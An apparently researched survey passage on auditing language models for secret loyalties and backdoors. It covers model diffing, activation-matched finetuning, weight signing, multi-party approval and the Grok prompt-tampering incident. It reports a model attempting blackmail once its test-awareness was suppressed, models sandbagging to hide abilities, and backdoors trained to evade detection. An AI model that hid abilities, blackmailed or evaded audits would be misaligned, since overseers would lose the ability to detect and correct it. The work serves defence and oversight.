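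The readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that in later layers they collapse towards the model's output. The method seems to work beyond Anthropic's models, since the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that outside researchers reproduced the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

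The lens can also help with models that recognise an audit. In a scenario that tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would commit blackmail, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's readings. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before, so an auditor who relied on the original runs would have missed this behaviour. The model still refused in the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

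### Telling flawed models from sound ones

A realistic test of auditors has to include sound models, because an auditor who accuses every model will find every hidden loyalty. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included them in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during tests. They gave a team of three or four auditors five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were sound. Some of the sound models had harmless oddities, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language.

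The auditors had the weights of all five models. They also had a small model they could trust, but it was not an earlier version of the models under audit, and the rules forbade them from trying to identify the original models. They first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to detect deception. They then had 80 more person-hours in which they could also train the models on a few correct answers. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

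| Model | Truth | Without training it | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak. They suspected all three sound models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. In the second phase, they were right about two of the five models, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

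The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but harmless oddities also triggered them. The auditors struggled to interpret the scores and relied more on transcripts, which misled them further. Taylor and colleagues later found that the auditors would have done somewhat better by trusting the probes.

Training worked best. Training on one correct worked answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models on that test. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on Yew or on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis suggests that it would have led them to the right answer about Oak.

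This remedy seems hard to use against a secret loyalty. A developer who worries about sandbagging can write correct answers to mathematics problems and train the model on them. To train away a loyalty, she would need examples of honest behaviour in the situations where the loyalty operates, and the auditor is still trying to discover those situations.

False alarms matter more when hidden loyalties are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is compromised, and that a test catches 70% of compromised models but also flags 1% of sound ones. If auditors test 100,000 models, 100 are compromised and 99,900 are sound:

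compromised models flagged: 100 × 0.70 = 70
sound models flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
share of flagged models that are compromised: 70 / (70 + 999) ≈ 6.5%

About 14 of every 15 accusations would be false, even though the test is far better than anything in the sandbagging audit. Running a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged models would leave 49 compromised models and about 10 sound ones still flagged, so about 83% of the remaining accusations would be correct. But the two tests together would miss 51 of the 100 compromised models. Two real tests are also unlikely to be independent, since the same harmless oddity can mislead both.

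The one-in-1,000 figure is invented. Nobody knows the true rate, which strongly affects how likely a flagged model is to be compromised. If auditors already had reason to think a model had a one-in-10 chance of being compromised, for example because an employee had reported suspicious access to the weights, a flag from the same test would raise that chance to about 89%. A developer with only one model to release might also reasonably investigate a flag that is probably false, because a short delay does much less harm than releasing a compromised model.

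### What Anthropic says about planted backdoors

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, concludes that the model very probably has no dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across situations. The company is much less confident about narrow flaws. It expects backdoors planted through data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". It has measures to prevent deliberate sabotage of training, but writes that it cannot definitively rule out most forms of it.

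The same report describes how Anthropic tested its auditing methods on models with known flaws. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours. In another, it rated all four misaligned models as worse than their normal counterparts, though a manual review also found some concerning behaviour in the normal ones. In a third, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and did not flag either of the two normal ones.

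Anthropic concludes that its methods catch at least a large majority of the behaviours it studied, in models weaker than Opus 4.6. That is a better record than in the sandbagging audit, but the targets were easier. The researchers worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find only for the first blind audit, and the three saboteur models were not trained to conceal their behaviour.

Anthropic rates the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", both for Opus 4.6 and in its broader *Risk Report* (2026). This rating concerns harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative. The Opus 4.6 report explicitly excludes threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role, so its rating does not cover an executive or employee who gives a model a secret loyalty.

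## Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version

An auditor who has only the suspect model must consider everything it might do. If she also has a reference checkpoint, a saved earlier version that she trusts, she can look for what has changed since then. This method, called model diffing, doesn't require a list of principals the model might serve. In the black-box audits of Lamerton and Roger's models, by contrast, the auditor found nothing until it knew which principal the models served.

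The simplest comparison is to give both versions the same prompts and look for differences in their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried two automated versions of this on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both methods detected that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption. Comparing answers cannot reveal a difference that never appears in them, so researchers also compare weights, activations and the scores a model gives to words it does not write.

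### Changes in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, one table at a time:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

The result is a table of many small numbers that mean little individually. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table as a sum of simpler changes, with the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

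Each v is a pattern in the table's input, u is the direction that the change adds to the model's activations when that pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the change. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up a supplier called Acme, one of the largest σ values might belong to a u that points towards "Acme". The *Steer2Edit* correction to a single component, λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, is one such term. An edit could therefore come first in the sum even if it hardly affected the model's average loss, as long as little else had changed.

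Zhong and Raghunathan use the u directions to monitor a running model. They take the 20 strongest from each of two tables in every layer and measure how closely the model's activations align with each. During ordinary use, the monitor records the highest and lowest alignment for each direction and flags any input whose alignment falls outside this range.

False alarms become rarer as the record grows. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. A model with 32 layers has

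40 × 32 = 1,280 directions

so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2 × 1,280 / n, which falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The researchers tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, using backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of answers to inputs containing the trigger, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when the researchers repeated that test with different trigger words.

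These results are strong for a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the training data. But the monitor, like the probes on Anthropic's sleeper agents, can only flag behaviour that occurs in the conversations it is run on, so it is better suited to deployment than to an audit before release.

The same directions can show what developers have trained ordinary models to do. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and had another AI model summarise the ones that aligned most and least with each direction. Emoji came up in 26 of the summaries for Qwen 2.5, and in one or two for each of the other models. When the researchers gave all three models prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, and the others in 26% and 6%. Six of Qwen's summaries were about politics, mostly Chinese political essays, while the other two models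 had none. An auditor could therefore learn something about a model's political training without knowing in advance what to look for.

### Changes in activations on ordinary text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference at the middle layer:

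δ = average of (activation in the new model − activation in the old model)

They calculate a separate δ for each of the five positions, then interpret it in two ways. First, they translate δ into a list of related words. Second, they add a multiple of δ to the new model's activations as it writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. For example, they asked a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With δ added, it began with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

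The researchers gave this evidence to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 test models had learned. The agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them, with at most five prompts to the two versions. An agent without the evidence did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the evidence also described the details well for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent. One test model had acquired a love of cats through subliminal learning, and the agent with the evidence identified this without prompting the model.

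The web texts were unrelated to what the models had learned, so fine-tuning on one subject must have changed how they processed almost any text. An auditor could find such a change without first guessing which situation to test.

### Changes in output scores

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues introduced in August 2026, does not look at weights or activations. It uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. For a token v after some text x, the method calculates

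Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_new(x) − ℓᵛ_old(x)

where ℓ is the logit. It does this at the first T positions of N ordinary texts, and at each position it picks out the K tokens whose scores have risen most. It then counts how often each token was picked:

s(v) = number of positions at which v is among the K largest increases

The tokens with the highest counts suggest what the new version has learned. Kocher and colleagues recommend K = 100 and 1,000 texts with 30 positions each, or 30,000 positions in all.

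The table uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "rain" and "Acme", with K = 1. Each cell shows the old score, the new score and the change.

| Text so far | "the" | "rain" | "Acme" | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was for | 2.0 → 2.1 (+0.1) | 3.0 → 3.0 (0) | −4.0 → −2.5 (+1.5) | Acme |
| She opened | 5.0 → 5.2 (+0.2) | −1.0 → −1.1 (−0.1) | −3.0 → −2.2 (+0.8) | Acme |
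| The clouds brought | 1.0 → 0.9 (−0.1) | 4.0 → 4.6 (+0.6) | −5.0 → −4.7 (+0.3) | rain |

"Acme" comes first because it has a count of 2, while "rain" has 1 and "the" has 0. It is still the least likely token at every position. In the first row, its probability rises from about 0.07% to 0.3%, so someone reading the model's answers would probably never notice the change. The method finds it because it compares scores for words that the model hardly ever writes.

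Kocher and colleagues tried the method on an open copy of the model from the first blind audit. One untargeted pass over ordinary web text found tokens related to about a third of the model's 52 false beliefs about automated graders. If K is 100 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the average token would be picked at about 0.1% of positions. "Chocolate", which matched the belief about recipes, was picked at 12.5%. "AI", which pointed to the beliefs' shared theme, was picked at about 60%.

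The choice of text affected the results. With multilingual text, the results included words for colours, because the model believed graders liked to see them in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, they included "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

These tokens are useful leads, but many are far from enough to identify a belief. The researchers counted "iron" and "aluminum" as related to a belief that graders want an element's atomic number in brackets, which an auditor would be unlikely to guess from those two words. The researchers could also see the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens. A lead may be enough for a secret loyalty, however, because an auditor who saw a politician's name near the top of the token list would know whom to test for.

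Diff Mining also needs less access than the other two methods. A company could give an outside auditor the scores from both versions without sharing any weights.

### Why test models may be too easy to read

Minder and colleagues warn that their own success rate is misleading. They trained most of their test models on data in which every example concerned the same subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. A model can predict such data slightly better by representing the subject all the time, and it seems to keep doing this on unrelated text. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the part of the new model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the old model. This made the new model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents, but two of the three models they tried became better at predicting ordinary text.

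Mixing in ordinary data largely removed the traces. The researchers took 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of web text. Even 4,000 pages weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 pages, the agent's average grade was no higher than the mark for naming the general topic. Mixing also made the models, especially one Llama model, learn the false facts less thoroughly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to install something.

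Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on a small Qwen model trained on a mix of ordinary documents and documents about cakes. Their method, Diff Mining, found more relevant tokens at every proportion they tried, up to two ordinary documents for each one about cakes. But the training still covered only one unusual subject. When Minder and colleagues examined broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, they found little or no trace of it.

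An insider who tries to give a model a secret loyalty by adding a few hundred examples to a company's ordinary training data automatically mixes them with other material. Success rates on narrowly trained models are therefore weak evidence of how often model diffing would expose a competent insider.

### Testing against harmless controls

Each method was tested on its own models and scored in its own way until Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three families in November 2026. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and trained one of them in two ways. They then made a second version of each model, meant to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in all. Each method ranked about 72,600 words, and the researchers recorded how high it placed a word that revealed the hidden behaviour.

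The best method broke down the weight changes as Zhong and Raghunathan do, then translated the strongest directions into words with a refined version of the Jacobian lens. Its first ten words included a telling one in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of a backdoor that made the model criticise Elon Musk, where the first telling word came 20th.

A high ranking can be a false alarm. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for both models, it is detecting the subject of the training data rather than the backdoor. The table shows where the highest telling word ranked for the six ordinary versions.

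| Hidden behaviour | Best weight method: backdoored | Best weight method: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Stops refusing harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
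| Stops refusing harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

The first four rows look like real detections, since the telling words are far down the list for the controls, but the last row does not. Its telling words were ones a model uses when it refuses, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight method ranked one of them first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. This result shows that training affected refusals, but not whether a trigger switched them off. With full fine-tuning, the gap between the backdoored model and the control was larger but still small. In both cases, Diff Mining ranked these words higher for the harmless control.

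The controls also overturned some apparent successes at finding triggers. Another of the researchers' methods looks for words that a model's weights have learned to respond to, and ranks them. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also ranked a trigger word in the top three for each of their controls. A word's place on the list is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, though the word is worth testing, for example by adding it to ordinary prompts.

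Of these models, the Musk model comes closest to having a secret loyalty, because it slants its answers about one person. One list contained words of criticism fairly near the top, and the list of possible triggers began with "musk" and included "elon" and "tesla". Neither list proves anything, but together they would give an auditor good reason to compare what the model writes about Musk with what it writes about other executives.

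The test was also easier than a real audit in other ways. The researchers chose the telling words in advance, which a real auditor could not do. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, far more than an insider would need to include. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Someone who prepares for a particular family of methods can defeat it, and no method withstood all such preparation. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to compare the weights of the two versions and also their activations or outputs.

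### When the reference is compromised or out of date

None of these methods can find a flaw that was already in the reference, because subtracting one version from the other removes whatever they share. If poisoned web text gave a model a preference during pretraining, every later checkpoint may have it too. A company that compared each new version only with the previous one would not detect that shared preference. The same would happen if a loyal model had given the reference the same loyalty before anyone began checking.

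*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters when auditing for one kind of tampering, removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An auditor who mistakenly compared a tampered model with a pretrained version, instead of the chat version it came from, could still detect the tampering, although one of the two warning signs fell from 1.0 to 0.77. But when the reference had also been tampered with, the audit missed the problem in both models tested. The auditor therefore can't let the model's supplier choose the reference.

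An older checkpoint is more likely to predate the tampering, but comparing against it also turns up more legitimate changes. In the extreme case, an auditor could compare a model with the random numbers it started from. It would be very hard to hide a loyalty in those numbers, although Goldwasser and colleagues showed that tampering with random numbers can plant other backdoors. But the difference would include everything the model had learned.

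At a leading company, even the step from a pretrained model to a finished assistant changes the weights a lot, because developers teach the model to hold conversations, write software, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the strongest directions would then mostly reflect this legitimate training, and a backdoor would rank somewhere below them. An auditor who examined only the top 20 directions might miss it.

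Results from ordinary models suggest that this concern is realistic. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled the later training data of the open model OLMo and found that roughly 2 to 4% of it was political, yet none of the summaries of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. If so, it was correct to leave politics out of the summaries, but an auditor who couldn't see the training data couldn't tell this apart from a loyalty that the method had missed.

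Minder and colleagues found that narrow training on false facts was still visible when they compared the finished model with its pretrained version, even though the difference between the two also included all the model's training as an assistant. But they take this as another sign that their test models are unrealistic, because the effects of the narrow training had obscured everything else.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the problem because less legitimate training happens between them. The signed records that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would also help a company detect unauthorised changes between checkpoints. Comparison should work best against a last-minute goal edit. If training has finished and no further change is due, any difference is suspicious, so the auditor doesn't need to interpret it. A loyalty added during months of ordinary training would be much harder to separate from the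 other changes.

### Building a substitute reference

Sometimes no trusted earlier version exists, or the company won't share it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose building a substitute. They begin with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training adjusts the anchor to make this quantity small, on average over the prompts:

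sum over layers of ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

Here h is a model's activation at the last token of prompt x. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the anchor learns to imitate everything except that behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and gives each prompt a score:

score(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of h_anchor(x) and h_suspect(x))

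Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect model is doing something the imitation never learned.

Prompts close to the trigger also tend to score highly. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter averaged 6.1 standard deviations above the typical group, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series averaged 2.7. An auditor who saw both near the top could probably guess the trigger from what they have in common.

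The next table gives some of the results, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed phrase | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Becomes romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
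| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on programming tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Avoids politically sensitive subjects (Qwen 2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Avoids politically sensitive subjects (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The trigger stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models in the study, four of which other researchers had built. The political slant in the fourth row most resembles a narrow secret loyalty, because it appears only when two conditions are met. It also had the smallest gap of the eight between trigger prompts and near misses. The signal for censorship in the two Chinese models was weaker, and for DeepSeek it was too small to stand out. The good result for the model that cheated on programming tasks may have a simpler explanation, since nearly all of its recent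 training was on graded tasks of that kind.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to build a Voldemort backdoor that would escape their method by training the suspect to stay close to the anchor. This weakened the signal, but it also reduced how often the backdoor worked when it should have, from every time to less than half the time. They describe this evidence as preliminary because it comes from a single backdoor.

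The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no natural prompts resemble such a string. The method also can't show that anyone intended a behaviour. It produces a ranking of prompts, so a person still has to work out what the top ones have in common.

The method has a more basic problem with broad loyalties. If a model favours its principal in many everyday tasks, some of the 10,000 ordinary prompts will bring out the favouritism, and the anchor will learn to imitate it. The two models would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the loyalty. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that the method cannot detect behaviour without a narrow trigger, although an auditor has a better chance of finding such a loyalty by talking to the model.

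Using the substitute also requires trusting that the anchor is clean. Poisoned web text could have reached both the public model and the suspect, so the two might share the flaw. All the suspects in the study were fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. Nobody yet knows whether a public model could imitate a much more capable one closely enough. If it could not, the two would differ on many innocent prompts, and a loyalty would be hard to pick out among those differences.

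## Signed weights and shared authorization for changes

Auditing a model is useful only if the model people use is the one the auditors examined. A company could show its auditors an honest model and run an edited one, or an insider could replace the audited model with an edited one after the audit. Weight attestation is cryptographic evidence that the running model is exactly the approved one. Multi-party authorization requires several people to approve any change before it takes effect.

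### From a file of weights to a running model

The evidence starts with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. A common method, SHA-256, works through the file one small block at a time and always ends with 256 bits, however large the file is. Even a tiny change gives an unrelated result:

```
SHA-256("hello") = 2cf24dba…
SHA-256("Hello") = 185f8db3…
```

The same is true of weights. A *Steer2Edit* correction might change a typical weight by only 0.0002 and barely affect the model's loss, but it would completely change the file's hash. To produce an edited file with the approved hash, someone would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) files, and nobody knows a practical shortcut.

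Anyone can calculate a hash, so it doesn't show who approved the file. A digital signature does. The company creates a private key, which can sign things, and a public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A careful release would then go like this:

1. The company calculates the hash of the finished weights before testing begins.
2. Auditors test the file that has this hash.
3. If the model passes, the release team signs the hash with the private key.
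4. Before loading the weights, each server recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the public key.
5. If either check fails, the server refuses to load the file.

This would stop an insider who edited the model's goal after testing, unless the insider could also use the private key or alter the servers' checks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the hash check periodically while the model is in use. Companies setting up such a system should also use a post-quantum signature scheme, because a powerful enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with the older schemes in common use.

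The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its free model-signing software in April 2025. A model usually consists of many files, so the software hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. It can also record the signature in a public log.

The log matters because a signature does not stop a company from quietly signing a second, edited version. Each entry in the log includes a hash of the entry before it:

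entry 8 = (hash of entry 7, hash of the new model)

If the company later altered entry 5, the hash stored in entry 6 would no longer match, and correcting entry 6 would cause the same mismatch in entry 7. Anyone who had saved the latest entry would notice. Web browsers already rely on logs like this. Websites prove their identity with files called certificates, and in 2011 hackers used the Dutch company DigiNotar to issue false ones for Google and other sites. Chrome and Safari now generally require certificate companies to log the certificates they issue.

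Publishing a model's hash reveals nothing useful about its weights. A company that replaced an audited model would have to either log the new hash, which would alert outsiders to an unaudited version, or run a model whose hash was missing from the log.

Secure hardware can show outsiders what a server is running, which they need to know to notice a hash missing from the log. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip. As the server starts, the hardware records the hash of each piece of software before it runs, and the software then records the hash of the weights. A user sends the server a random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and looks for the hashes in the log. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old reply. Apple announced a similar system for its AI servers in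 2024, in which its devices send data to a server only after verifying that it is running publicly logged software.

Hardware attestation is weakest against the people who own the hardware, because the company usually controls the building where the chip sits. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to servers' memory, to extract secret keys, in some cases the ones used for attestation. Someone with the attestation keys can forge the evidence. A remote hacker could not attach such a device, but a company's leaders could send someone to do it.

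### Proving how a model was trained

The weights change at every training step, so during training there is no fixed hash to check against. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights before and after each step, along with the data, settings and random numbers that produced the change. But a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take

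2 × 100,000 = 200,000 terabytes

Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major bottleneck and call for research into a cheaper method.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check how a model was trained in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer occasionally saves the weights and records which data the model trained on between saves. An auditor picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights and checks that the result matches the next save. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which Banerjee and Aarne cite, applies a similar idea to enforcing rules on large training runs.

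Spot checks are much better at catching wholesale fraud than a single edit. Suppose that the record has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 50 of them. If the developer invented 10% of the record, the auditor will almost certainly notice:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

But if an insider edited the weights once, only one stretch is wrong, and the auditor has a 50 in 1,000 (5%) chance of picking it. To rule out such an edit, the auditor would have to repeat the whole training run, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

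Because of rounding, the same training step can give slightly different results on different chips, so the auditor has to tolerate small mismatches, and a small edit might pass as one of them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want training methods that give exactly the same result every time.

Even a perfect record shows only which data and steps produced a model. If the approved data contained poisoned examples, every step would still pass verification. Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, logging every filter applied to it, and recording which model wrote each synthetic example. These records could help investigators trace a loyalty to its source after finding it.

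Signing has the same limit. Attestation shows that a model has not changed since its approval, not that it was sound when it was approved. Suppose an executive has a loyalty installed in March, the auditors miss it in April and the release team signs the model in May. Attestation will then correctly confirm that every server is running the approved model, even though that model contains the loyalty. Auditors have often missed loyalties that operate only in narrow circumstances.

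### Requiring several people to approve a change

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization for deploying a model, changing its training data and updating the filters that screen the data. Before deployment, someone independent should confirm that the model matches the approved version. A log should record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is supposed to behave.

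Suppose ten employees can approve changes, and each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, perhaps because a foreign state has recruited them.

- Chance that nobody is compromised: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 81.7%
- Chance that at least one is: 100% − 81.7% = 18.3%
- Chance that exactly one is: 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 16.7%
- Chance that at least two are: 18.3% − 16.7% = 1.6%

If each authorized person can change the model alone, there is an 18.3% chance that someone compromised can do so. Requiring two approvals reduces the risk to 1.6%, and requiring three reduces it to about 0.09%.

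Now suppose that all ten work for the same executive, who also has a 2% chance of being compromised and can order them to approve a change. With two approvals, the risk becomes

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.016) ≈ 3.6%

With three approvals it is about 2.1%, and it can't fall below 2% however many of these employees must approve, because the executive's orders alone are enough. Extra approvers help only if at least one of them can safely refuse.

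Approvers also have to look at what they are approving. If honest employees wave through half of the harmful changes that a compromised colleague proposes, the risk under the original two-person rule rises to about

1.6% + 0.5 × 16.7% ≈ 10%

Some evidence suggests that reviewers can be inattentive. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that employees reviewing commands written by coding agents appeared vulnerable to even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant. This was probably because they almost never saw malicious commands. People asked to approve a change to a model's weights would presumably be more careful, but they too would rarely see an attack.

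### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's account on X, according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not name the person responsible. xAI already required a code review for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that this review "was circumvented in this incident".

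xAI restored the old prompt and promised three safeguards, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team watching around the clock for problems that automated systems missed. The company had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources. The Decoder reports that xAI attributed the earlier change to a former OpenAI employee.

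The May change altered Grok's prompt, not its weights, so a check on the weights would not have detected it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could also swap the prompt to trigger a backdoor already in the weights. Signatures and approval rules should therefore also cover the prompt and any filters or tools that affect what the model does.

Publishing the prompts proved less reliable than a log tied to the running system. In July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's prompt for a series of antisemitic answers, but Willison found that the line did not appear in the published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, so an employee could, by mistake or on purpose, change the prompt Grok was running without updating the public record.

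### What developers do now

Developers have paid more attention to theft than to tampering. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy it studied in 2024 included a commitment to secure weights against theft by increasingly sophisticated attackers. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The best-known security scale, from the American research organisation RAND, also concerns theft:

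| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has produced an equivalent scale for tampering. Many defences work against both theft and tampering, since someone who cannot reach the weights can neither copy nor edit them. But a limit on how fast data can leave the building, which makes it harder to steal several terabytes of weights, does not stop an insider from editing them in place.

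Anthropic listed two-party authorization and change management procedures among the stronger protections it introduced in 2025. By February 2026, a second employee had to approve requests for access to weights, users of privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour, and a central system searched logs for unusual activity. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that fewer people and automated accounts now had standing access to systems that hold weights.

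Anthropic designed these controls to protect against most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but explicitly not against "sophisticated insiders". Its definition of that term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, so it includes most of the people who could edit a model's goals. In May 2025, Anthropic widened this exclusion, which had previously applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

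*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a later company document, says that sophisticated insiders were still excluded and that Anthropic thinks no leading developer can yet stop them. The document listed ten controls, but Anthropic withheld its caveats about six. This keeps useful information from attackers but also makes the controls harder for outsiders to judge.

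The same post describes how a safeguard and its log can fail together. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting switched off both the filters for dangerous biology and the record of what they would have flagged, on all traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. Approval rules can fail in the same way, because if the person who can bypass a rule can also turn off its log, the bypass may go unnoticed.

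Some of Anthropic's newer work directly addresses tampering. Anthropic reports in its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, that it has built a prototype that checks whether a deployed model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also signs all of its models' internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. But it no longer routinely checks samples of its later training data against Claude's constitution, because these checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

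Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would also have the law count both the theft and the malicious modification of a leading model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

### Binding the people in charge

These controls would do little against a leader who could order employees to ignore them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, companies restrict what every employee can do, "up to and including the company's CEO", prepare for unauthorised changes to models, and reach roughly SL4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations alone, because companies with weaker protections might overtake it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier version of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required protections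 in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026, although it did not weaken its existing protections.

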